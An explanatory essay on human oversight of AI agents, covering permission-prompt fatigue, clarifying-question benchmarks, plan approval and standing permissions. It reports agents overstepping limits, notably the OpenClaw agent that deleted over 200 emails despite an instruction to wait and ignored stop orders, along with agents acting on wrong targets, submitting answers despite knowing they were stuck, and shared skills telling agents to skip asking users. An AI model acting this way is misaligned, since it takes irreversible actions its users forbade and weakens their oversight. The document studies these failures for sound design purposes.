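The approval rate alone can't show that people have stopped reading. Suppose a user would refuse one request in 200 if she read them all. She would approve 99.5% of requests if she read every one, and 100% if she read none. Both rates are above 97%, and the difference between them would be hard to see in practice. To measure attention, we have to know which requests the user should have refused.

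The comparison with plans has a similar weakness. A plan comes before the work, when the user is thinking about the task, and it contains many choices she might want to change. She can reject it because she prefers another approach, even if she sees no danger in it. A command to list the files in a folder gives her much less to disagree with. The 39% shows that Claude Code's users are willing to say no, but they might also reject few commands because few are objectionable.

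Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, so many people find the prompts disruptive enough to turn them off. They may be tired of the prompts, or they may have considered the risk and judged it low.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about how they decide whether to approve an agent's requests. How closely participants examined a request depended on its consequences, the importance of the task, their trust in the agent and the time they had. Salerno and colleagues conclude that a permission system should not treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may reflect fatigue. Interviews and surveys are better at finding the reasons people are aware of than at detecting habituation, which people can't observe in themselves.

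### A dangerous command among harmless ones

Anthropic also reports an experiment that avoids the problem with approval rates. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The dangerous command did not run, even if the tester approved it.

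Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, stopped the command. The automated reviewer that Anthropic was promoting as a replacement blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers stopped about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. With these values of r, asking the user in the hotel example is worth the interruption only if the chance of error exceeds 12% early in the session, or 40% after 50 prompts.

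With 1,053 people, the usual margin of error is about two percentage points either way, so chance is not a serious concern. A more important doubt is that Anthropic published the result to justify making its automated reviewer the default, so it had an interest in showing that people review badly. The setting also matters more than chance, because the testers worked in an environment set up for the study, where a destructive command could not harm their own projects, and they may have assumed this.

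Earlier research on browsers suggests that laboratory studies can overstate how often people click through warnings. Akhawe and Felt describe a laboratory study of 57 people by Schechter and colleagues, in which 53% of all participants clicked through a warning at a bank's website, but only 36% of those using their own passwords did. In a study by Sotirakopoulos and colleagues, 46% of participants said they had clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. Laboratory studies recorded click-through rates of 55% to 80% for a slightly older version of the Firefox SSL warning, compared with 33% in ordinary use.

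Developers working on their own projects might therefore catch more dangerous commands than the testers did. If the approval rate fell in the same proportion as in Schechter's study, from 53 to 36, people would still approve about 59% of the dangerous commands. This is only an illustration, because the proportion may not carry over. On the other hand, developers see these prompts for months and nobody has told them they are being evaluated, which may make them less careful than the testers.

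The decline during the session is equally consistent with habituation, tiredness and growing trust. Trust could grow because fifty harmless prompts are good evidence that the next one will be harmless. Anthropic does not report how the timing of the dangerous prompt was chosen or how many testers were in the late group. If faster or less careful testers tended to get through more prompts before it appeared, the decline would look steeper than it is for any one person.

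Repetition during the session also doesn't explain most of the failure, because about 83% of testers approved the command even early on. They may already have been habituated to similar prompts, or failed at one of Cranor's later steps. The students in the phone experiment began by refusing 87% of risky apps, but they had just learned exactly which four permissions to refuse. The two tasks differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only weak evidence that reviewers do much better when they know what to look for. A developer who reads the whole prompt may still approve a destructive command if they don't recognise it as destructive.

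Work outside Anthropic suggests the same. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions under different permission systems. A human explicitly approved most of the overreach at the time. Yan's study was also a simulation, so it has the same limitation that the stakes weren't real.

### Changing the prompt to win attention back

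The simplest remedy for habituation is to vary how the warning looks. *From Warning to Wallpaper* (Anderson, Vance and colleagues, 2016) tested this before the same research group ran the phone experiment. Scans of 25 people showed that attention declined less for changing warnings than for fixed ones, and mouse movements from 80 people on their own computers suggested the same. Together with the phone experiment's 76% and 55% after three weeks, these results give this remedy the best evidence of a lasting effect, though it slows the decline rather than stopping it.

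This striking design would suit an agent less well than an app store. If every one of the 206 prompts on the Lisbon trip jiggles or turns red, the user has to look harder at 200 harmless requests to find the few that matter. The software could keep the design for risky actions, but it would have to identify them first, and it could use the same information to drop most of the other prompts.

Another remedy draws the eye to the detail on which the decision depends. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013), in *Your Attention Please*, tested it by sending people to evaluate online games, one of which appeared to need a Microsoft program. In the suspicious version, the installation box named the publisher as "Miicr0s0ft". Several designs blocked the "install" button until the user had done something involving that name:

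- wait about four seconds while the letters appeared gradually;
- move the mouse across the name;
- type the name out, with copying and pasting disabled.

The obstacle appeared only when the user moved the mouse towards the risky option, so refusing remained as easy as before. The best designs cut the share of people who chose the risky option by up to half. A second test used a box that requested access to all the user's files. The effects were similar in size, but the sample was smaller.

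Each person in those two tests saw only one such box, so the tests measured attention to something fairly new. A third test examined habituation. Participants answered the same dialog many times while the highlighted field contained nothing useful, and then the field changed to show information they needed. People were two to three times as likely to make an informed decision with the blocking designs as with the plain dialog. According to the review by Vance and colleagues, only 14% of users in this study spotted the change immediately, and even three times that rate would be 42%. The test also took place in a single session, so it doesn't show whether people would learn to type a name without thinking after a month.

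Some of these designs included a forced delay, but always together with something that directed attention to the name, so the results don't show that a countdown alone works. A user can look away until it ends. Frequent delays also add up. Four seconds on each of the 206 prompts would add almost 14 minutes to the Lisbon trip. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues expected typing to be annoying and thought it might be appropriate where a mistake would be particularly severe. A large payment might qualify, but archiving a newsletter would not.

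Extra clicks seem to achieve even less. In the browser study, Firefox users had to click three times to get past an SSL warning, and 84% of those who made the first two clicks also made the third. More people got past Chrome's malware warning, which took two clicks, than Firefox's, which took one. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once and then click as often as they have to. People would probably also click through an "Are you sure?" after an agent's permission prompt, unless it told them something new.

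### Asking less often

All of these designs try to regain attention lost to earlier prompts. Showing fewer prompts would avoid some of that loss. In a follow-up experiment, *Harder to Ignore?* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2014), participants saw a dialog at one of four frequencies before its content changed. Vance and colleagues report that a higher frequency cut the proportion who noticed the change at once to a third. Because the experimenters set the frequency, this is more direct evidence than the browser figures that repetition causes the problem. However, the experiment did not follow people for weeks.

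The partial recovery in the scanner supports using the same remedy over a longer period. In the phone experiment, too, students did better on a risky app after at least a day without warnings, although this result was only just statistically significant. An agent that saved its minor questions for one daily review might benefit from this recovery, as long as the review did not become another long list to click through.

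Fewer prompts would also make each one more informative. If one prompt in 200 concerns a real problem, a user who approves them all is right 99.5% of the time. If the software removes 190 of the harmless prompts, one of the remaining ten deserves a refusal, and reading them becomes worthwhile even for someone who decides only on past experience. The browsers' malware warnings worked under even better conditions, because a reliable list of dangerous sites determined when they appeared. An agent has no such list for one person's calendar and inbox, so something else has to separate routine actions from the rest, and any dangerous action wrongly classed as routine will go ahead without a prompt.

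## Clarifying questions and plan approval before work starts

Many prompts appear mid-task because nobody settled the point at the start. If the agent learns beforehand that the user will join Thursday's client meeting by phone, it doesn't have to interrupt her later, when she may approve without reading. But to ask in advance, the agent has to notice what the request leaves open. It can then ask the user, or write a plan and let her correct it.

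### Choosing the question that changes the most

The agent can find a good question by listing the plausible readings of the request and working out what it would do under each. It then asks about the difference where a wrong guess would cause the user the most trouble.

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides a useful checklist for listing the possible readings of a request. The checklist comes from a US standard for access control and covers the action the user wants, the object it applies to and the environment in which it takes effect. In the Lisbon request, the action is unclear because of the phrase "clear out". The object is also unclear, since "the meetings that clash" may or may not include a call that overlaps only with the taxi to the airport. The environment is unclear if the agent can't tell whether a calendar belongs to the user alone or to her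 whole team.

Most requests have many readings, and most of the differences don't matter. Some invented figures show how the agent could rank them:

| Open point | Best guess | Chance it is wrong | Cost if wrong | Expected saving from asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aisle or window seat | Aisle | 50% | 2 minutes | 1 minute |
| Archive or delete the inbox | Archive | 40% | 3 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
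| Move the client meeting or join by phone | Move it | 30% | 40 minutes | 12 minutes |

The last column multiplies the chance of an error by how bad the error would be, as in the earlier rule of thumb, and assumes that the user answers correctly. The agent should ask about the meeting, even though it is most sure about the meeting and least sure about the seat.

In the inbox example, the user might lose an hour if the agent deleted messages she wanted to keep. If there is a 60% chance she wants them, deleting would lose her an average of 36 minutes, compared with 1.2 minutes for archiving. A cautious default such as archiving therefore removes most of the need to ask.

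Some methods measure only uncertainty. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) has the model score how much the request leaves open, from 0 to 1, before it acts, and requires it to ask if the score reaches a set threshold. A score of 0.5 means that the user probably has an unstated preference about at least one choice. That description would fit both the seat and the client meeting, but the scale ignores the consequences of a wrong guess. *CONTRA* (2026) is closer to the ranking in the table, because it collects many possible questions and keeps those whose answers would change the agent's behaviour.

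All of these methods are limited by the agent's list of readings. If that list doesn't include joining by phone, the client meeting never gets into the table.

### What to look up, what to assume and what to ask

The agent can look up the conference dates, the user's usual airport and when her colleagues are free, and it can check which meetings overlap with the flights. Asking her for these facts would waste her time.

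When a choice is easy to reverse, the agent can make an assumption and tell the user. For example, it can archive the messages instead of deleting them, or book an aisle seat on a flight the evening before the first session. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, a 2026 paper on research agents, sorts responses to vague requests into those that ask a question, those that state an assumption and proceed, and those that show no sign of noticing the ambiguity. Stating the assumption gives the user a chance to object, even if the agent acts just as it would have without noticing the ambiguity.

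That leaves the client meeting, which only the user can decide about because it depends on a relationship the agent knows little about. The user also has to decide whether to spend more than €900, and the agent can ask about this in advance if a quick search suggests that prices are high. The opening message could then be short: "I'll fly you out on Wednesday evening and archive your inbox without deleting anything. Should I move Thursday's client meeting, or will you join from Lisbon?"

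### Silent assumptions and needless questions

Agents often guess when they should ask. Ji and colleagues tested the programming agents Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and OpenCode on 69 maintenance tasks, such as deleting old branches or restarting a service. They worded each task in 32 ways. Some wordings named the exact object, while others used a phrase like "the old one" when there were several candidates. The agents ran without permission prompts but could still stop and ask. Software then checked what had changed.

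When the agents acted, they hit a wrong target, went further than necessary or both in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, depending on the agent and model. Only two of the 32 wordings fully specified both the action and the object, so this isn't an error rate for ordinary work. More worryingly, the agents acted almost as often when the wording placed the task on a shared or live system, where a mistake would do more harm.

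The opposite error is to ask when the request already contains everything the agent needs. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured both errors in *Ambig-SWE*. They took 500 reports of software problems that human reviewers had judged sufficiently detailed, and used a language model to write a vaguer summary of each. The agent received either the full report or the summary, and could question a second language model that had the full report and played the user. In the neutral instruction, they told the agent that it could ask if anything was unclear. In the strongest, they told it that questions were critical to success.

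| Model | Asked about a full report (neutral → strong) | Failed to ask about a vague one (neutral → strong) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8% → 3% | 44% → 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% → 36% | 81% → 10% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0% → 6% | 97% → 66% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46% → 93% | 57% → 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% → 0% | 100% → 100% |

For most models that responded to it, encouragement reduced one error but increased the other. Llama ended up asking about nearly everything. Only Claude Sonnet 4 reduced both errors. Newer models have replaced all of these, but the results are a reason not to rely on an instruction such as "ask if unsure". The test was also fairly easy because the summaries were much vaguer than the full reports, whereas a real request may lack just one detail.

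In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) made the gaps harder to find. Each of their 300 programming and database tasks had three to five gaps. One task asked for a count of "quick pit stops" in motor racing without defining "quick". They scored an agent on recall, the share of gaps it asked about, and precision, the share of its questions that addressed a gap. Precision matters because an agent could find most of the gaps by asking fifty questions.

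Claude Opus 4.6 did best on the database tasks, with a recall of 61% and a precision of 54%. It solved 91% of these tasks at least once in three attempts when given all the information, but 39% when it had to ask for the missing parts. GPT-5.3-Codex had a recall of only 14%, and its success rate fell from 86% to 5%. On the programming tasks, all four models solved less than 10% when they had to ask.

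The design explains part of this fall, because an agent could pass only if it filled every gap. If an agent has an independent 80% chance of finding each of four gaps, it finds all four only 41% of the time. An agent could still complete many everyday tasks after guessing one detail wrong. The simulated human also answered only questions about gaps on a prepared list, so a sensible question about something else counted as irrelevant.

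Agents did not always ask a question when they noticed a gap. Trinh and colleagues sorted the failures into three broad groups, one of which concerned alignment with the task. In 45% of Claude's failures in that group, Claude recognised in its written reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway, so better detection alone would not have fixed these cases.

### How much good questions help

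When agents do ask questions, they recover much of the performance they lose to vague requests. In a separate experiment, *Ambig-SWE* required the agents to question the simulated user about the vague summaries. Claude Sonnet 4 then reached 89% of the success rate it had with the full reports, while Llama 3.1 reached 54% of its own.

Searching the code before asking questions also helps. The Claude Sonnet models did this and then asked for what they couldn't find, which took about four questions per task. Qwen 3 Coder asked straight away, partly about details it could have found in the code, and needed about six questions to get a similar amount of information.

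A single agent may also be too occupied with the task to notice missing information. *Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) therefore uses one agent to write the code and another to look for it. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the two agents solved 69.4% of vague programming tasks, compared with 61.2% for a single agent that did both jobs.

*When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a blog article about the revised paper, reports that an agent that couldn't ask solved 54.8% of the tasks and one with the full description solved 70.4%. The questions therefore closed nearly the whole gap. The two-agent system asked nothing on 31% of the tasks. It solved 76.9% of these, compared with 77.6% for the agent that couldn't ask, which suggests that not asking was mostly the right choice. With another model, Kimi K2.6, the system had the same overall success rate but asked about 3.6 times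 as many questions, which would make it very different to work with.

*CONTRA*, however, reports that the method from *Ask or Assume?* often misses necessary questions. With a limit of five questions, *CONTRA*'s own method balanced recall and precision better on all four models tested. Both results can be true, because an agent can pass a programming test by guessing correctly, while a benchmark that scores its questions counts every necessary one it failed to ask. A correct guess is enough for an aisle seat, but the €940 trip needs the user's consent even if the agent guesses correctly.

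The simulated users in *Ambig-SWE* and *HiL-Bench* answered at once and never lost patience. *Ambig-SWE* acknowledges that its simulated users may have been more cooperative than real people. A busy person might ignore a fourth question or answer it carelessly, so the gains from asking questions are probably smaller in practice.

### Training models to ask

Training that rewards a model only for finishing tasks does little to encourage clarifying questions, because a lucky guess gets the same reward as asking first. Some researchers have therefore started to reward the questions themselves.

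Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, trained a small model called CLARITI to ask questions before another model starts work on a software problem. Its reward has four equal parts:

- the report doesn't already contain the answer;
- the question fits this particular problem and doesn't repeat a general template;
- the user can be expected to know the answer;
- the answer is of a kind that affects whether the agent succeeds.

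The researchers removed different kinds of information from reports and measured the effect. Error messages seemed to matter most, although the margins of error overlapped.

Given 250 vague reports, the coding agent solved 22.4% without any questions, 36.8% with CLARITI's questions and 35.6% with questions from GPT-5, a much larger model. With the full reports, it solved 41.6%. The results for CLARITI and GPT-5 differed by only three tasks, so their questions were about equally helpful, but CLARITI asked 3.0 per task and GPT-5 asked 5.1.

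It is easy to overlook whether the user can answer a question. The traveller knows whether she will phone in to a meeting, but probably not which fare code allows changes. When the researchers removed answerability from the reward, the success rate fell to 24.4%, hardly better than with no questions. They conclude that unanswerable questions do harm by cluttering the text the agent works from. They may be right, but the share of answerable questions fell only from 37% to 34%, which seems too little to explain such a large drop.

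Trinh and colleagues used a simpler reward. Their model gained 0.3 points for a question that addressed a real gap, lost 0.1 for an irrelevant or repeated one, and received a final bonus based on the share of gaps it found. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa. This suggests the model learned a general skill, though each test had only 30 tasks.

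Such a reward assigns a value to the user's time. Leaving the bonus aside, three irrelevant questions cancel out one relevant one, so the model gains by asking whenever a question has more than a 25% chance of being relevant. That threshold may suit a programmer at her desk, but it is too low for someone boarding a plane. A model trained with one fixed value would need another way to adjust to the situation.

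*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* proposes rewarding assistants that change orders or book services for asking questions that both reduce uncertainty about the user's goal and make later tool calls more reliable. Without the second condition, the reward could favour questions that don't make those calls more reliable, such as one about an aisle seat.

### Approving a plan

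With plan approval, the agent writes down the steps it intends to take, and the user edits, approves or rejects them before the work starts. A plan for the Lisbon trip might look like this:

1. Fly out on Wednesday evening and back on Friday night, in an aisle seat.
2. Book a hotel near the venue with free cancellation, keeping the total under €900.
3. Move three internal meetings to the following week, and keep Thursday's client meeting as a phone call.
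4. Archive all 200 messages and delete nothing.

A plan can expose a misunderstanding that the agent hasn't noticed. For example, a user who intends to stay with a friend can strike the hotel from a travel plan, even though the agent would never have thought to ask whether she needed one.

The user can correct only what the plan shows. "Tidy the inbox" wouldn't show whether the agent will archive emails or delete them, and "resolve calendar conflicts" wouldn't show that a client is involved. A useful plan lists amounts, the people affected and anything the agent can't undo. It should leave out searches and look-ups so that it's short enough to read.

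Research systems give users different ways to work with a plan. Zhou and colleagues mention Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system for general tasks that lets the user reject a plan, pause the agent while it works or approve specific steps. A similar assistant could let the traveller approve the plan as a whole and the payment separately. Cocoa, a system for research tasks, builds on computational notebooks, which are documents made of blocks that a person can edit and run one at a time. The user and the agent write and carry out the plan together. On the Lisbon trip, she might choose the hotel herself and leave the flights to the agent. Zhou and colleagues point out that systems like these give users control but don't determine when they should use it.

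Approval improves the result only where the user knows something the agent doesn't. She can correct a wrong assumption about her client, but she can't tell from the plan whether the airline's website will accept her card. A tidy plan may make her more confident in both cases. The agent also may not follow the approved plan, as the mismatched dates in Zhou and colleagues' first study showed. Developers therefore have to judge plan approval by counting errors in the finished tasks, because users could come to trust the agent more even if its work doesn't improve.

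### When things change during the work

Questions and plans can settle only so much in advance, because much of what matters becomes clear only once the work is under way. To test this, Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database tasks and let it ask questions, but denied it access to the databases, so it had to find the gaps from the request alone. Its recall fell from 61% to 11%. The drop was smallest for contradictions, which were often visible in the request.

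The researchers chose gaps that appear during the work, so the figure overstates the problem for ordinary requests. But the Lisbon trip does have such a gap, because the agent can't know that the only decent combination costs €940 until it has seen the prices.

People also discover what they want by looking at a result. One participant in Zhou and colleagues' first study got a result far from what they had intended, and said they could have clarified what they meant if the agent had stopped earlier. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) tests agents on this with 75 programming tasks. A simulated user starts with an incomplete request, reviews the agent's plan, inspects the work and reveals further requirements along the way. Unlike a person who hasn't yet formed an opinion, this user knows the requirements from the start, but the agent has to cope with late changes in either case.

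Good questions can come partway through a task. According to the blog article on *Ask or Assume?*, the two-agent system with Claude asked 42% of its questions early in the task and 43% in the middle. A simpler agent that could also ask questions asked 98% of them at the beginning.

A plan can allow for this by stating its assumptions and the conditions for checking back with the user. For the Lisbon trip, the agent might check back if no flight and hotel fit within €900, if a colleague can't make any of the new times, or if the client asks to meet in person. The software should enforce such conditions where it can, for example by blocking any payment that would take the total over the limit. A condition that the user wants to keep for future trips can become a standing rule.

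When the plan changes, the user needs to approve only the change. If the hotel fills up, the agent can show her the new hotel and price beside the old ones. Sending the whole plan again would make her search for the difference, and after a few rounds she would probably stop looking. But small changes can add up. She might accept a hotel slightly further away, then a later flight, then a shorter stay, even though she would have rejected all three together. So the agent should compare each new version with the plan she originally approved, as well as with the latest one.

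An agent also can't state assumptions it hasn't noticed. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested whether another model could find them. They collected 100 real programming sessions in which a user had objected to something the agent did, such as a clean-up that risked deleting saved data. Eight models read the record up to the objection and tried to identify the decision the user should check and the evidence for it. None scored above 0.61 out of 1 on any of three measures, even when software had organised the record for them. So a second model could add some missing assumptions to the agent's list, but the user couldn't treat the list as complete.

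## Setting permissions in advance

The €900 limit on the Lisbon trip applies to one task. The user can make a similar limit a standing rule for every trip, and the software will apply it without asking her again. Good rules could remove most of the trip's 206 prompts. But the user has to write them before she knows what the agent will try to do, and the software has to recognise the actions she meant them to cover.

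### The parts of a standing permission

"You can manage my calendar" leaves almost everything open. A more careful permission has up to six parts:

| Part | What it settles | Example for work trips |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of action | What the agent may do | Move meetings, but not cancel them |
| Object | What it may do this to | Internal meetings in the user's own calendar |
| Limit | How much, or how often | Up to three meetings per trip |
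| Recipient | Who may receive a message, data or money | Colleagues at her company |
| Expiry | When the permission ends | The day she returns |
| Revocation | How she can end it sooner | A switch in the settings that works at once |

Some rules, such as "Never delete my email", don't need a limit or a recipient. But when a rule allows something, each missing part widens the permission. Without the recipient, the agent could move a client's meeting, and without the expiry date, it could still rearrange her calendar next year.

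A standing permission is consent to actions the user hasn't seen. This consent means little unless it is specific enough for her to tell what it covers, she understands what the agent could do with it, and she can withdraw it. Withdrawal stops only later actions, so it helps most when she learns early how the agent is using the permission.

### Android's permission lists

Early versions of Android, Google's operating system for phones, collected this kind of consent from millions of people. Before an app was installed, the phone listed the permissions the app requested, out of 134 that existed in Android 2.2. The user could accept the whole list or cancel the installation.

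*Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) reported how many people read and understood these lists. In an online survey of 308 Android users, 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. Since people tend to exaggerate how careful they are, the researchers also watched 25 others install a coupon app on their own phones. Of the 24 they could classify, four looked at the permissions, ten knew about the list but ignored it, and ten had never noticed it. Three of those who ignored it said they used to read it.

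Survey participants also understood permissions poorly. Each had to say what three permissions allowed an app to do, and only eight of 302 got all three right. The scoring was strict, since an answer had to include every correct option and no wrong one. About half of the answers included at least one correct option. Some errors probably came from the large headings. Under "Services that cost you money", 27 people thought the app could charge their credit card, almost as many as the 30 who correctly said it could make phone calls.

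The lists did help a minority of users. A fifth of the people in the laboratory study could describe cancelling an installation because of its permissions. Most users, however, gave nominally specific but uninformed consent.

Since version 6.0, released in 2015, Android has let apps ask for sensitive permissions while they are running. An app can ask to use the camera when the user is about to take a picture, so she can see why it needs access. This works fairly well when an app needs a few permissions for obvious purposes.

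An agent's needs are harder to predict, because they depend on what it finds during the task. If it asked for every permission at installation, the user would have to give it access to her email, calendar, files and payment card in case it needed them. If it asked each time a need arose, she would face the stream of prompts again. Asking only at first use doesn't solve this either, because access to email covers both finding a hotel confirmation and deleting 200 messages.

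Agents can also discover new tools from many services during a task, and no central authority checks whether a tool's description covers everything it does (Yan, 2026, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*).

The company that makes the agent can't set permissions that suit everyone. Michael and Roesner give the example of a rule that allows passport details to be sent only to the websites of recognised airlines. The rule would obstruct a traveller who books through a specialist agency, and it would still be too permissive for one who never wants her passport details sent.

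### Rules that exist only in the conversation

The easiest way to set a rule is to tell the agent. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, gave a rule to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that she had connected to her email. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026). The agent had worked well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox, but it deleted more than 200 messages from her real one.

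Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots of instant messages in which Yue orders the agent to stop. The agent kept going, and she had to run to the computer it was working on.

The instruction to wait was probably lost when the software summarized the conversation. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation gets too long, the software around it may replace the older parts with a summary, a process known as compaction. LatestLY's *OpenClaw Error* places the failure during compaction of the large inbox, and Dataconomy writes that a technical process removed Yue's safety constraints. Both accounts rest on Yue's own posts, so the details are less certain than they would be after an independent investigation.

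If this explanation is right, the agent's weeks of good behaviour on the smaller inbox were weak evidence of how it would behave on the real one, because the smaller inbox may never have triggered compaction. If the mail software had enforced the rule, it would have held each deletion in either inbox for her approval, regardless of what remained in the model's context.

Instructions from elsewhere can also override what the user said. One source is skills, which are reusable packages of instructions that people share and agents load when a task calls for them. In *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, Sanko and Tian (2026) analysed 1.53 million skills in English and estimate that about one in 17 contains a line that loosens human oversight, such as an instruction to proceed without asking the user. About 70% of these lines apply unconditionally. Most were written to let the work run without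 interruption, not out of malice.

The estimate is rough. In a test against human labels, the classifier found 61% of the lines that loosened oversight, and 30% of the lines it flagged did not loosen it. Sanko and Tian also counted what skills contain, not how often agents follow them. Still, a user who has told her agent to ask before sending email may not know that a skill she installed includes an instruction not to ask. A skill can cancel a check that exists only as an instruction. If the software enforces the check, a skill can't remove it but can still lead the agent around it, for example with an instruction to use an option that skips the usual tests.

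### Turning a rule into a check

Michael and Roesner divide the enforcement of a user's rule into three steps: the user specifies the rule, the system derives an internal version of it, and some mechanism enforces that version when the agent acts. The 21 proposals in their survey handle each step differently.

Six proposals let the user write rules in ordinary language, and five offer fixed choices such as "always", "once" and "never". Three use labels that mark data as private or public, two accept structured rules about tools and their inputs, and one lets the user write program code. (One proposal offers two of these methods.) The other five don't let the user state a rule, and instead predict one from her request or the situation.

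In the second step, nine proposals can use the rule exactly as the user set it. Four have an AI model translate it into a more formal version, which can introduce errors. For example, the model might translate "Don't bother my clients" into a ban on emailing them, and the software would then enforce that ban but still let the agent move the clients' meetings.

For the third step, twelve proposals use a deterministic mechanism, usually ordinary program code, so the same call always gets the same answer under the same rule. Several others have an AI model either judge whether an action complies or write the checking code. These methods handle vague rules better, but the model can make mistakes, and an attacker may be able to mislead it.

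None of the 21 proposals fully combines rules that are easy to set, a formally precise version of those rules, and deterministic enforcement. These aims conflict because ordinary language is easy to write but vague, while rules precise enough for a program are tedious for most people to write. Michael and Roesner believe all three can be combined, since different proposals already achieve two of them.

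Only six of the proposals clearly let the user change or revoke a permission, and two of those allow it only between sessions. Two others adjust their rules after each decision the user makes, but she can't prevent or reverse the changes. If she lets the agent email a client once, she might not be able to stop it from treating that as a general permission.

Commercial agents were better at letting users change their settings, with exceptions. When Michael and Roesner gave Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, access to a folder, they found no way to revoke it within the app. New sessions started without access, but when they reopened the old session, it still had access. In OpenAI's ChatGPT, chat mode required approval for every action that needed permission, and users couldn't give approval in advance. Agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no permission settings and used Gmail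 freely. These tests date from May and June 2026, and such products change quickly.

Enforcement also depends on recognising what a tool does. A rule against deleting things fails if the software doesn't identify "tidy mailbox" as a tool that deletes messages. Yan built a program that sits between the agent and its tools and uses a language model to label each tool by its consequences, such as spending or deleting. In a simulation of "never" rules, the program failed to stop 14% of tools in forbidden categories and needlessly stopped 4% of other tools. Asking the user about uncertain cases cut the misses to 11% but raised needless interruptions to 7%.

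The test deliberately included ambiguous and risky tools, so ordinary ones should cause fewer errors. But the program gives each tool a single label, so if a mail tool can both archive and delete, the label doesn't show which a particular call will do. Yan concludes that the labelling isn't reliable enough to serve as a security boundary on its own.

### A simulated day under three permission systems

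Even perfect enforcement only carries out the rules people set. To find out what rules they choose, Yan ran an experiment in August 2026 with 113 people in the United States who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised an assistant through the same simulated day, in which it sorted the inbox and calendar, got the user to the airport and finished the travel plans. The day's goals required 11 of the 18 scripted actions, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

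One group approved or denied every action. A second group decided only on the actions that an automated reviewer passed to them, which included all seven cases of overreach. The third group first set four standing rules, for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. For each, they chose whether the assistant could act without asking, had to ask, or was never allowed to act. The researcher had assigned every action a category beforehand, so labelling errors could not affect the results.

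| | Approve every action | Automated reviewer | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval rate when asked about overreach | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Time on decisions and rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote their own rules had the weakest protection. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The adjusted gap to the group with the automated reviewer was 14.5 points, but it was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. All three groups allowed nearly all the required actions. The rules did not reliably save time either, although the half-minute or so spent setting them would matter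 less over many days.

### Why the rules protected people less

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Almost half of the participants chose "ask" for all four categories. With an "ask" rule, the user still has to decide each time the agent requests permission.

Prompts fell from 18.0 to 10.9 per person, but the rules people wrote accounted for only about two of the 7.1 prompts removed. The other five were removed because five of the 18 actions, such as searching the inbox, fell outside the four categories and ran automatically for everyone in this group.

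Most of the overreach then got through because people approved it when prompted. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran in this group, users explicitly approved 133, and 15 ran under "allow" rules. If these participants had approved overreach at the same rate as those who were asked about everything, they would have blocked about 61% of it, slightly more than that group did.

It is less clear why they approved so much more. The strictest people may have chosen "never" and so not seen the prompts, leaving more permissive people to answer them. This can't explain the whole difference, because even if everyone who didn't see a prompt would have refused, the approval rate would still have been 54%, compared with 40% and 46% in the other groups. People may also have relaxed because they felt their rules already protected them, though the experiment didn't test this. The groups were also small enough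 that chance may have played some part.

Fatigue is an unlikely explanation, because the group that saw all 18 prompts refused the most overreach. Removing harmless prompts also did not make people stricter. Overreach accounted for seven of the ten prompts shown to the automated reviewer's group, compared with seven of the 18 shown to the group that saw them all, but the reviewer's group approved slightly more overreach. This counts against the hope that people will judge well once they see only the prompts that matter. But the session took about 11 minutes, too short to show the benefits of avoiding weeks of repetition.

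People may have approved some of the overreach for good reasons. In the group that decided on everything, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome even though they hadn't asked for it. A user who approves an action authorises it, so the action isn't necessarily a mistake. Excluding the phone call, the approval rates were still 32%, 40% and 61%. Some people also contradicted their earlier answers. Before the simulated day, participants had said how they would want the assistant to handle examples of each kind of action. In 56 cases, someone in the rules group had answered "never" and was later asked to approve the matching action. They approved it in 24 of those cases.

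The categories were also too broad to make firm rules attractive. A "never" rule for spending would have blocked both the lounge pass and the ride the user had requested, while an "allow" rule would have let both through. Across all categories, "never" rules blocked 31 overreach actions and 11 required ones. Breadth is only part of the explanation, though. Both actions involving private information were overreach, so "never" would have been the best rule, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it. Participants couldn't know in advance that both actions would be overreach, so keeping the option open must have seemed sensible.

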